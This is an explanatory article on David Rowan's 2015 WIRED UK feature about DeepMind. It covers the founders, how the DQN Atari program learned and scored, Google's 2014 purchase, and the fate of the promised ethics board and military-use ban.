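# David Rowan's 2015 WIRED UK feature on DeepMind

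## The article, its author and DeepMind in 2015

"DeepMind: inside Google's super-brain" is a magazine feature about DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google bought in 2014. David Rowan, then editor of the technology magazine WIRED UK, wrote it. The magazine published it online on 22 June 2015 and also ran it as a cover story. Rowan interviewed DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The feature covers a program that had taught itself to play Atari video games, the sale to Google, the ethics board Google promised as part of the sale, and the founders' views on human-level AI and its dangers. This account draws on independent sources, including works that cite the feature and other records of the same people and events, and not on the article's own text.

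WIRED UK is the British edition of the American magazine WIRED, launched by Condé Nast in 2009, twelve years after an earlier British edition had closed. In the second half of 2013 its circulation was about 57,500 copies in print and digital. Rowan edited it from the start and was editor-in-chief for eight years, according to The Drum's *Wired replaces David Rowan and Scott Dadich* (2017). *Wired UK magazine appoints Greg Williams as new editor* (Beeson, 2017) reported that he was leaving to build his own business and work with startups. Before WIRED he had worked mostly in newspapers. According to *David Rowan*, a short biography on the website Edge, he trained at The Times and wrote weekly columns there on technology and trends. He also edited several sections of The Guardian, and then ran The Jewish Chronicle.

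### DeepMind in mid-2015

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The more usual founding date is 15 November, but Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind*, an online chronology, gives September. Hassabis was already describing the project in public that August. *DeepMind and Google*, a long article by the journalist Hal Hodson, opens with Hassabis, aged 34, speaking at a conference beside San Francisco Bay that month. He starts to talk about ways of building something, stalls in the middle of the sentence, and then says "AGI".

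Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do. Narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. The definition of AGI is loose, since it doesn't specify how many tasks a system can fail at and still count, or whether the human is an average person or an expert. The range between narrow AI and AGI is also wide. A program that learns dozens of different games, like DeepMind's best-known work in 2015, is broader than Deep Blue but still nowhere near AGI.

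The company's stated mission was to "solve intelligence", then use intelligence "to solve everything else". The first step meant AGI research, and the second explains why the founders wanted a general system. A narrow system has to be redesigned for each new problem, whereas a general learner could in principle move from one problem to the next. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, a short joint statement for Edge, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) hoped for better ways of extracting insight from data and help with "some of our toughest global challenges". They expected the ideas to come from machine learning and systems neuroscience, the study of how networks of brain cells produce behaviour. Google DeepMind, formed by DeepMind's 2023 merger with the Google Brain laboratory, still describes AI "and ultimately" AGI as a force for enormous change in its statement of purpose.

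When Rowan's article appeared, DeepMind was a Google subsidiary with one famous result, the deep Q-network (DQN), a single algorithm that could learn 49 different arcade games. Gibney (2015) had reported on it for the journal Nature four months earlier, in *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*. The company was still fairly obscure outside the field. As a rough measure, Timelines lists the number of works on Google Scholar that mention "DeepMind" as 478 for 2015, 1,440 for 2016 and 4,740 for 2019. Much of the later fame came from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, after Rowan's article was published, and the far stronger Lee Sedol the following March.

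### The three founders

Hassabis, born in London in 1976, came to AI through games. He reached master standard at chess at 13. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of a 2026 biography of him, describes how he skipped a year of classes at ten to concentrate on chess and kept up with school from textbooks in his bedroom. At 17 he was co-designer and lead programmer of Theme Park, a simulation game that sold several million copies. After a computer science degree at Cambridge, he worked briefly at Lionhead Studios and then founded his own games company, Elixir Studios. Its first title was meant to simulate the politics of an entire fictional country, but it came out late and much reduced in scope. The studio closed in 2005.

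Hassabis then did a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London (UCL), finishing in 2009. His best-known finding there concerned people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory. Doctors already knew that such patients lose memories; Hassabis and his co-workers showed that they also cannot properly imagine themselves in new situations. This suggested that remembering and imagining rely on some of the same brain processes, and Hassabis was looking for such clues about how to build AI. In 2015 he was vice president of engineering at Google DeepMind and, according to Edge's *Demis Hassabis*, led all of Google's work on general AI.

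Legg, a New Zealander, was the theorist. His master's thesis at the University of Auckland was on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical account of ideal prediction in which a reasoner considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to the simpler ones. He later worked at Webmind, the startup of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and in the early 2000s the two of them helped bring the term "artificial general intelligence" into use, when most researchers thought the subject was for cranks. His 2008 doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", grew out of work in Switzerland with Marcus Hutter on AIXI, a formal description of an agent that would choose the best possible actions in any computable environment. No real computer could run AIXI in full, but it gives a precise definition of perfectly general intelligence, which engineers can then try to approximate. Legg met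 Hassabis in 2009 at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, where both held research posts. The Edge statement of 2015 lists him as "AI Researcher". By 2017 his job as chief scientist included recruitment and leading the company's safety work.

Suleyman had no scientific training. Born in London in 1984, he began a degree in philosophy and theology at Oxford and left at 19. As a teenager he helped set up the Muslim Youth Helpline, a telephone counselling service. He then worked on human rights policy for Ken Livingstone, the Mayor of London at the time, and started a consultancy, Reos Partners, that applied methods from conflict resolution to social problems. He worked as a negotiator and facilitator for clients including the United Nations and the Dutch government. At DeepMind he was initially chief product officer. After the sale he became head of applied AI, responsible for getting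 the company's technology into Google's products.

### The feature as a source

Wikipedia's biographies of Hassabis and Suleyman both cite Rowan's feature, mostly for personal facts. The Hassabis article cites it for the founding of DeepMind with Legg and Suleyman in 2010, his meeting with Legg at the Gatsby Unit, and the family connection through which he knew Suleyman. The Suleyman article cites it for his parents' work (his Syrian father drove a taxi and his English mother was a nurse) and for how he came to know Hassabis, whose younger brother was his best friend. It also cites the feature for Suleyman's recollection that he and Hassabis often talked about how they could do some good in the world. The biography of Legg does not cite the feature but uses other sources, including a 2017 Business Insider profile.

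Some of these facts are better supported than others. Anyone can check the year of the company's founding against public records, and other published accounts also place the first meeting of Hassabis and Legg at UCL in 2009. Only Suleyman and Hassabis were present for their conversations, so a founder's recollection is about the best source available. An encyclopedia can reasonably use it, though memory can be wrong and the founder had a company to promote.

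### What interviews with founders can establish

A profile like this is good evidence of what the founders chose to tell a journalist in the middle of 2015. People's accounts of their own motives tend to change once they know how things turned out, and a dated interview records an earlier version. The founders also put some of the same things in writing that year. In their joint statement for Edge, Hassabis and colleagues wrote that they had been "standing up for" the safety and ethics of AI as a serious subject, and that some researchers had been very sceptical of DeepMind from the start. So they were willing to raise safety without a magazine editor prompting them. But the statement and the interviews come from the same three people, so agreement between them shows that the founders were consistent, not that they were right.

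Judging whether the technology worked requires measurements. In the same month as the feature, Suleyman, DeepMind's head of applied AI, told a machine learning conference in London that the company's deep learning tool was running in many of Google's production systems. The remark, which Timelines records, may well have been accurate, but it doesn't identify a product or include a figure for how much any product improved. A reader can conclude only that Suleyman wanted the audience to know the tool was in use. The Spectator credits Hassabis's "persuasive charm", along with his intellect, for the 2014 bidding war in which Google, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk competed for DeepMind, then four years old. He was probably persuasive in magazine interviews too, which is another reason to treat the interviewees' claims with care.

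Safeguards are even harder to judge from interviews, because they depend on an organisation's binding commitments, which are usually in documents that outsiders have not seen. DeepMind's first big health project, which began within weeks of Rowan's article, is a good example. In July 2015 doctors from the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in the National Health Service, approached the company about software that would use patient data. Suleyman signed an agreement with the group on Google's behalf on 29 September, and the transfer of records began on 18 November. In February 2016 DeepMind announced the project as Streams, a phone app to help clinicians deal with acute kidney injury, but did not mention that it had received a huge number of identifiable records.

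Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, compared the public statements with the contract. The statements were about kidney injury, but the contract also allowed DeepMind to build tools for diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". It put no limit on the use of AI, although DeepMind had said it was not using any for the moment. The data covered every admission, discharge and transfer at the hospitals over more than five years, including those of people who had never had the blood test that the kidney alerts depended on. DeepMind had also promised never to link the records to Google accounts or products. Powles and Hodson found "little to no legal foundation" for that promise in the parties' dealings, but accepted that there was no reason to think it insincere.

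That last concession matters most for reading a founders' profile. An interviewer can form a fair idea of whether someone means what they say, but even if Suleyman had given the same assurance in person and meant every word, the contract would still have allowed more than he described. DeepMind and the Royal Free replied to their critics that they were not using the full scope of the agreement, which may be true. Powles and Hodson point out that nobody independent had examined the company's systems, so the public could not tell. The terms came to light because New Scientist obtained a copy of the agreement in April 2016. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law by handing over the records of about 1.6 million patients.

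## How the Atari program learned and how well it played

DeepMind published two versions of its Atari program, DQN. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described the first, which played seven games and helped attract Google. The second played 49 games and appeared in *Nature* in February 2015.

Both versions used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward was the change in the game's score. DeepMind gave the program the picture, the score, a signal when a game ended and the set of joystick moves it could make, but no rules, no list of the objects on the screen and no examples of good play.

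### From pixels to joystick moves

The Atari 2600, a home console from the late 1970s, draws a 210-by-160-pixel picture 60 times a second. DQN converted each picture to greyscale and shrank it to 84 by 84 pixels. It then stacked the last four pictures, because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. This stack is the state, written s.

The state went into a convolutional neural network, the standard kind of network for images. Such a network slides small filters across the picture, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Training sets the filters, so nobody has to design them. The final layer had one output for each joystick action, and the seven games used in 2013 had between 4 and 18 actions each.

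Each output was an estimate of Q(s, a), the total future reward the program can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for less, because a discount factor, γ (gamma), multiplies a reward once for every decision that separates it from the present. DQN used a γ of 0.99, so a point 100 decisions away counted for about 0.37 of a point. The program picked a new action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, so 100 decisions took less than seven seconds.

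Mnih and colleagues plotted these estimates during a stretch of Seaquest, a submarine game. The predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared at the edge of the screen and peaked just before the program's torpedo hit it. Once the enemy was gone, the value fell back to roughly where it had started.

Most of the time DQN made the move with the highest estimate, but it made some at random because a program that always follows its current estimates may miss better moves. At the start of training every move was random. The random share then fell steadily to 10% and stayed there.

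### One update, worked through

The network's first estimates are meaningless, and nobody can supply the right ones, because nobody knows the true value of moving left in a given frame of Breakout. DQN works out a better estimate from what happens next. Say the program takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The training target is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the new state. The target adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best next move. If the game has ended, the target is simply r. Training then changes the network's weights to reduce the squared error, (y − Q(s, a))².

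Suppose that in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, the network estimates the value of moving left at 2.0. The program moves left and the ball breaks a brick, which earns a reward of 1. The highest estimate for any action in the new state is 3.0. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, so the original estimate was 1.97 too low and the squared error is about 3.88. If the update closes a tenth of the gap, the new estimate is about 2.2. The real steps were much smaller, and because all the estimates share the same weights, each step also changes the estimates for similar states.

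If the ball had hit nothing, the reward would have been 0 and the target 2.97, still higher than 2.0. So a move that scores nothing can gain value by leading to a promising position. Over many updates, value spreads backwards from the moment of scoring to the moves that led to it.

Scores vary widely in scale between games, so during training DeepMind counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. This let the same settings work in every game, but the program couldn't distinguish large rewards from small ones.

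### Experience replay and the target network

Researchers had known the update rule for decades, but combining it with a neural network was risky because the estimates could grow without limit. DQN used two techniques to keep the learning stable.

Experience replay means storing past moves and training on random samples of them. DQN kept its most recent million steps, each recorded as a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed, and drew samples in batches of 32. This lets the program learn from the same step many times. Random sampling also breaks up runs of nearly identical frames, which carry little new information. Mnih and colleagues describe a worse problem with learning from moves in order, a feedback loop that can trap the program in a poor strategy. If moving left currently looks best, the program goes left, nearly all its new data come from the left side of the screen,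 and the network adapts to that side alone. Training on a mix of old and new moves weakens this loop.

In *From Pixels to Actions*, a 2015 post on Google's research blog, Kumaran and Hassabis reported that performance deteriorated severely without replay. They compared replay to how the hippocampus rapidly reactivates recent experiences during rest. Hassabis had studied this brain region for his doctorate.

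The 2015 version added the other device, the target network. The target y depends on the network's own estimates, so each update also changes the target. Raising the value of one Breakout position tends to raise the value of the next, which looks almost the same, and that raises the target again. DeepMind therefore calculated targets with a separate copy of the network, which stayed frozen while the main network learned. The program replaced the frozen copy with a new one every 10,000 steps.

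*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a follow-up that reused DQN's network and settings, found that even with these devices, DQN overestimated its future rewards in all 49 games. This happens because DQN takes the maximum of noisy estimates, which tends to select the action whose value is most overestimated. Suppose every action in a state is equally valuable, and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1. With m actions, the highest estimate is then too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, or 0.6 for four actions and about 0.89 for eighteen. Correcting for this raised the median score across the 49 games from 93.5% of the human level to 114.7%.

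### Results on 49 games

In 2013 DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of its seven games and an expert human player on three: Breakout, Enduro and Pong. The 2015 test covered 49 games. DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all of them, and compared the results with a professional games tester's. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, DQN outperformed previous machine learning methods in 43 of the games.

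Points in Pong and points in Space Invaders are not comparable, so DeepMind used a human-normalised score, a game score rescaled so that random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%:

100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In Breakout, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN beat random play by 399.5 points and the tester beat it by 30.1, so DQN's margin was 1,327% of the tester's. DQN had learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and knocked them out from the back. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring an underground temple, the tester scored 4,366.7 while DQN and random play both scored 0, so DQN's margin was 0% of the tester's.

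The table gives these and a few other results from the scores that *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reprints.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,652 | 1,976 | 121% |
| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 10,596 | 78% |
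| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 15,693 | 2,311 | 13% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,367 | 0 | 0% |

DeepMind set the threshold for human-level play at 75% of a professional tester's score, and DQN reached it in 29 of the 49 games. It outscored the tester in 23, slightly fewer than half. Gibney wrote at the time that the program could beat a professional in more than half the games, which is true only if reaching 75% counts as a win.

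The Video Pinball figure of 2,539% shows how the measure can mislead. DQN scored about two and a half times as many points as the tester, which is impressive, but the percentage exaggerates the result because the formula divides by the tester's very small margin over random play. A few scores like this pulled the average over all 49 games up to 241%, so the median of 93.5% is a better guide. The human benchmark is also only one person's play, and an expert in a particular game might do far better.

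### Why Montezuma's Revenge defeated it

DQN learns from rewards, and in Montezuma's Revenge the rewards are sparse. The player has to climb down ladders, cross a rope and jump over a rolling skull before reaching a key, the first thing that scores points. A wrong move on the way is usually fatal, and random joystick movements almost never reach the key.

The update rule doesn't help in this situation, because when every reward so far has been zero, the targets contain only the network's own estimates of future rewards, with no score to correct them. The program has no reason to prefer a move towards the key over a move away from it. In Breakout, by contrast, random play breaks a brick or two in almost every game, which is enough for learning to start.

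Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got round the problem of sparse rewards by starting the program from points that human players had already reached. It did substantially better than earlier learning methods on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, another game with few rewards. The improvement supports the explanation that sparse rewards made these games hard to learn, since the program did better when humans had done part of the exploring. However, this method no longer relies on the screen and score alone.

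Ms. Pac-Man has plenty of rewards, but DQN scored only 13%. Gibney attributed this to DQN's difficulty in linking actions with distant consequences. The discount factor probably contributed, because a γ of 0.99 gives almost no weight to a reward 1,000 decisions away, which is just over a minute of play.

### How general was DQN?

Kumaran and Hassabis called their system the first demonstration of "a general purpose learning agent" that could handle a wide variety of tasks directly from raw pixels. The claim is fair if it is about the learning method. Earlier Atari programs relied on hand-designed features, which often exploited the way many games give each type of object its own colour. DQN had to learn to detect objects itself. Nathan Sprague, a machine learning scientist at James Madison University, told Gibney that it was "surprising and pretty impressive" for one system to learn several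 games without any tweaking. The games are also a reasonable test, because commercial designers made them to entertain people and had no stake in whether a particular algorithm succeeded.

DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game. The network that excelled at Breakout couldn't play Pong. Both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle, so a person who has played Breakout already knows most of what Pong requires. Gibney reported that mastering one game left the system no better at tackling the next. The 2015 work therefore used one fairly general method to produce 49 narrow networks, each about as specialised as Deep Blue.

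Each of those players also needed a lot of practice. The standard training run was 200 million frames, or about 38 days of non-stop play, while the human expert in the 2013 comparison had about two hours on each game.

There is some doubt about how well DQN had learned even the games it played best. An Atari game starts the same way every time and responds identically to the same moves, so a program might memorise a successful sequence. DeepMind tried to prevent this by making the program wait for a random number of frames at the start of each test and by adding some random moves. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) includes results from a harder test, in which the program took over from positions that a human expert had reached. DQN still scored 1,149% in Breakout, but its score fell from 43% to 7% in Alien and from 70% to slightly worse than random play in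 Asterix. The median over the 49 games dropped to 47.5%. These tests also ran for up to 30 minutes instead of five, so the new starting points may not explain the whole drop. Even so, some of DQN's skill seems to have depended on reaching familiar positions.

### Agent57 and the games of 2026

DeepMind's *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of an expanded Atari set. The best earlier programs had beaten it on 51 or 52 games and often learned nothing in the rest.

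To deal with sparse rewards, Agent57 gave itself a bonus for reaching situations that were new to it, either within the current game or over its whole training. This encouraged exploration even before it had scored any points. It learned 32 strategies together, some mostly for exploring and others for scoring, and a separate controller picked whichever was proving most useful. At 0.9999, the highest discount factor it could use, a reward 1,000 decisions away keeps about 90% of its value.

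Agent57 needed even more practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its scores after 90 billion frames, about 47 years of continuous play. In Alien, it scored only about 3,100 points after the first billion frames but reached 253,000 by the end. MEME, the newer program in that paper, scored 41,000 in Alien after 200 million frames, the length of DQN's training run. Agent57 also learned each game separately, so, like DQN, it couldn't carry what it learned from one game to another.

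By 2026 researchers were testing that ability more directly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of original puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a player needs the first time they see a game, compared with people who are also new to it, so millions of practice games don't help. People could solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1%.

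Six months later the gap had closed. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, where the model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its internal reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with this software, the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score also depended on the special software.

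A single trained model, GPT-6 Astra, plays every ARC game, including ones it has never seen, which no DQN network could do. The comparison is not quite equal, because GPT-6 Astra had a vast amount of prior training, whereas DQN began with random weights. The ARC games are also turn-based, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

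## The sale to Google and the ethics board

Google confirmed on 27 January 2014 that it had bought DeepMind, which was just over three years old and had no product on sale. The founders gave up all ownership of the company but negotiated limits on what Google could do with their technology. Neither side has published the contract that set those limits, so most of what is known about them comes from interviews and anonymous sources.

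### Investors and rival bidders

DeepMind's first big investor was Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley billionaire who funded the 2010 conference where Hassabis first presented the company. Hodson reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited, mainly to get a minute with Thiel. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours for his biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), described the meeting at a launch event (transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*). Thiel had been a chess champion, so Hassabis talked to him about the balance between the bishop and the knight and didn't mention the company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis made his pitch.

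Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind first raised, according to Hodson. Mallaby says Thiel bought half the company for about $2 million. He considers that price absurdly low, but says nobody else would invest in an AI startup whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. Later backers included Elon Musk, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Horizons Ventures, a Hong Kong fund. By the time of the sale, DeepMind had at least 50 staff and had raised more than $50 million, according to a source quoted in ETCentric's *Deep Learning*, a digest of the first news reports.

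Hodson puts the early investors' return at 5,000%. That would have turned £1.4 million into about £71 million, less than a fifth of the £400 million that Google is usually said to have paid. Half the company would have been worth £200 million. If both accounts are right, the later funding rounds must have greatly reduced Thiel's share.

Thiel's partners eventually stopped investing because they could see no product. Google was interested, partly because of its co-founder Larry Page, whose father had studied neural networks in the 1960s. Facebook was in serious talks with DeepMind in late 2013, according to the technology news site The Information. In Mallaby's version, Hassabis approached Mark Zuckerberg mainly to have a fallback and to hurry Google along. Over dinner, Zuckerberg was thrilled by AI and promised to make it central to Facebook. Hassabis then brought up augmented reality and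 3D printing, found that Zuckerberg was just as thrilled by those, and decided that Zuckerberg wasn't serious. This account probably came from Hassabis, and Zuckerberg might tell it differently.

Musk tried to buy the company too. Hassabis turned him down on the grounds that Musk had no serious computing power at the time. In 2015, Musk co-founded OpenAI as a rival to Google.

### What Google paid

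Google did not disclose the price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), the news agency AFP's report on the day of the announcement, mentions estimates of between $400 million and $500 million. The news site Re/code, which broke the story, had reported $400 million, and The Information then reported more than $500 million. Five years later, Hodson put the price at $600 million. Mallaby gives £400 million, or $658 million.

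Currency explains some of this variation. A pound was worth about $1.65 in January 2014, so £400 million and $658 million are the same price. The early figure of $400 million is harder to explain. Someone may have confused dollars with pounds, or the estimates may have treated deferred payments differently. Hodson mentions that the founders and early employees had "earn-outs", which required them to stay for some years to collect their full share, and a reporter could reasonably have counted that money or left it out. The £400 million figure has the best support, because it was already circulating in 2015 and Mallaby repeated it after long access to Hassabis.

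### Why the founders sold

Accounts differ on whether DeepMind needed the money. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Mallaby thinks independence was never realistic, because the research needed so much capital. In his view, Hassabis "cunningly" persuaded a Californian company to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on research in London.

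DeepMind's later accounts mostly support Mallaby. In 2017 the company spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million, about 70% of its purchase price. The £54 million it billed other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, covered about a quarter of its staff costs. A games business would have had to be extremely successful to fill that gap. However, DeepMind could spend this much only because Google was paying, and an independent DeepMind might have hired fewer people and made slower progress.

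Hassabis gave a different reason in November 2015, at a public lecture he gave in London for the Royal Television Society and the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Bell (2015) reports in *Will smart machines out-create us?* that when an audience member said he had "taken the Yankee dollar", Hassabis replied that DeepMind had joined Google partly because senior people there liked the idea of its ethics committee. He added that DeepMind was still based in London and worked as a "semi-autonomous unit". The money was relevant, since Hodson estimates that Hassabis's own stock was worth around £100 million, but his bargaining over an ethics committee suggests that he did not care only about the price.

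### The ethics and safety board

The public first heard about the board through a leak to The Information, not from Google. Suleyman pushed hardest for the board among the three founders, according to *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's biography on the internet forum LessWrong.

Hodson's 2019 article has the fullest description of what Google agreed to. In the year before the sale, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if DeepMind ever created any, and Google could not take over that technology on its own authority. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this was solid legal protection and much more than a cosmetic concession.

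The board in Hodson's account would have decided who controlled the technology, a far stronger power than most people would expect an ethics board to have. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, said at the time of the sale that an ethics board should merely raise issues that software designers might overlook, according to Stanford CIS's *More on DeepMind*. A board of that kind gives advice, which the company can ignore.

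Even on Hodson's account, the board's power had two weaknesses. It applied to AGI, which did not exist, so the board might have had no say over the narrower systems DeepMind was building. It also depended on someone willing to enforce the contract. The parties were Google and DeepMind, and after the sale Google was DeepMind's only shareholder. DeepMind's managers would have had to take their own employer to court, when it paid for their research and could replace them. Outsiders had no obvious way to enforce a contract they had not signed or seen.

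A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. If so, they had a real say in its decisions, but their membership also made the board less independent, because it was meant to oversee their work.

Reactions at the time were mixed. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity, praised Google's decision. His more immediate worries were rapid job losses and mass surveillance. One machine learning researcher told Re/code that the board smacked of "self-aggrandizement" and that the field was a very long way from having to worry about AI ethics.

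Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, were more concerned about the secrecy. They asked what had worried DeepMind enough to make it insist on a board. Google had bought seven robotics companies the previous December, including Boston Dynamics, which had contracts with the US military, and people were speculating about robot armies. Lin and Selinger pointed out that Google might only want to improve its search engine. Outsiders couldn't tell because the companies had explained so little.

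In January 2017, three years after the sale, the Guardian asked what had happened to the board. DeepMind still would not say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. When Hodson sent detailed questions about the Review Agreement two years later, DeepMind declined to answer them and said that ethics oversight had been "a priority for us from the earliest days". That may be true of the founders' intentions. Secrecy can also have benefits, since members of a confidential board may speak more freely and avoid outside lobbying. But the board could have kept its discussions confidential and still published its members' names. Without those names, outsiders could not check whether the members had conflicts of interest.

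DeepMind took a more open approach in its health division. Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of well-known figures from British healthcare and technology, who had no duty of confidentiality. One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with his resignation told Hodson that he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. He had asked whether its members could have the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, the panel's chair, argued that its freedom to speak in public made it more radical than Bracken had expected.

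The panel could criticise DeepMind but could not stop a decision by Google. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind said no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent. The episode suggests that oversight had little effect on Google's decisions unless a contract gave the overseers real power. It doesn't prove that the AGI agreement was equally weak, because that agreement was supposed to be legally binding.

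### The exclusion of military uses

The other main safeguard was a ban on military use. Hassabis told his London audience in 2015 that DeepMind had "already ruled out obvious things such as military or intelligence applications". In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, an interview for TIME, Perrigo (2025) writes that Google promised in the 2014 contract never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes. Perrigo does not mention intelligence work, and without the contract's text it is impossible to say whether a spy agency's use of the technology would have been a breach.

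This promise was easier to check than the one about AGI because it applied to technology that already existed, and large military contracts tend to become public eventually. But as with the AGI promise, only DeepMind could hold Google to the contract.

In 2018 Google adopted a broader policy, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Its published AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google could change this policy at will, and in February 2025 deleted the list. By then, Perrigo writes, the 2014 pledge was "no more", and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries, among others. It is not clear when or how the contractual ban ended. Perrigo mentions that DeepMind had been restructured since 2014. Hassabis did not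 dispute Perrigo's description of the original contract.

Perrigo asked whether Hassabis had compromised to get the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said he didn't think so. He explained the change by saying that the world had become much more dangerous and nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win, so companies needed to work with governments. He added that capable AI was widely available, because anyone could download models such as Meta's Llama or those of the Chinese company DeepSeek and use them for anything. DeepMind planned to focus its custom work for governments on areas where it was especially strong, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and he argued that it had a moral duty to help there.

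These are serious arguments for allowing some military work. Google's refusal to sell a model makes less difference if an army can download a similar one for free. But that argument doesn't apply to the custom work, which he says DeepMind does better than anyone else. He defended that work by citing its defensive purposes, but the sales Perrigo asked about were not limited to cyber defence and biosecurity.

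Hassabis also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that DeepMind had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. This is hard to reconcile with the ban he described in 2015. A ban rules out a military contract however large its benefits, whereas this test permits one if the company judges the benefits large enough. Replacing the ban with the test changed the rule, though he may have had good reasons for doing so.

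### The attempt to leave Google

The founders soon wanted more independence than the 2014 terms gave them. In Mallaby's account, summarised in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards taking DeepMind out of Google, and lawyers and bankers then spent three years trying to get Google to let it go. Mallaby devoted a chapter to the episode, and told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that Hassabis "didn't like it" when he wrote about it.

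Hoffman's pledge was very large for a research company, but it would have run out in under three years at DeepMind's 2017 rate of loss. It would have lasted about one year at the rate Mallaby says Google was spending in London, nearly one billion dollars a year. An independent DeepMind would soon have needed other investors, who might have wanted commercial results as much as Google did.

The founders had some bargaining power because many of the researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and could easily have found jobs at Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's famous results were also good publicity for Google. But Google owned all the shares and funded the company. A source close to DeepMind told Hodson that Alphabet had pushed back the founders' earn-outs by two years, which gave them a financial reason to stay.

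Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Singh (2021), summarising the Wall Street Journal's report in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, writes that DeepMind's leaders had proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and the kind of legal structure that non-profit groups use. After the talks failed, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. Such a board could hardly keep AGI out of Google's sole control, as the founders had intended when they bargained for a board in 2014.

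### The merger with Google Brain and the change of 2026

Until 2023 Google ran two AI laboratories, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in California. They had competed for years and, according to Mallaby, did not get on. In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hassabis told Mallaby that this was war and that OpenAI had "parked the tanks on our front lawn". In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged the laboratories into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge.

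The merger gave Hassabis more power within Google, since he now led the development of its main AI models, the Gemini series. It also made a separation much harder, because DeepMind was now building technology central to Google's business, whereas Google could in principle have done without its earlier research. Mallaby regards the merger as a great success and says Google overtook OpenAI within two and a half years. He also thinks the failure to leave worked out well for Hassabis, because Google's profits pay for research that OpenAI has to fund with money from investors.

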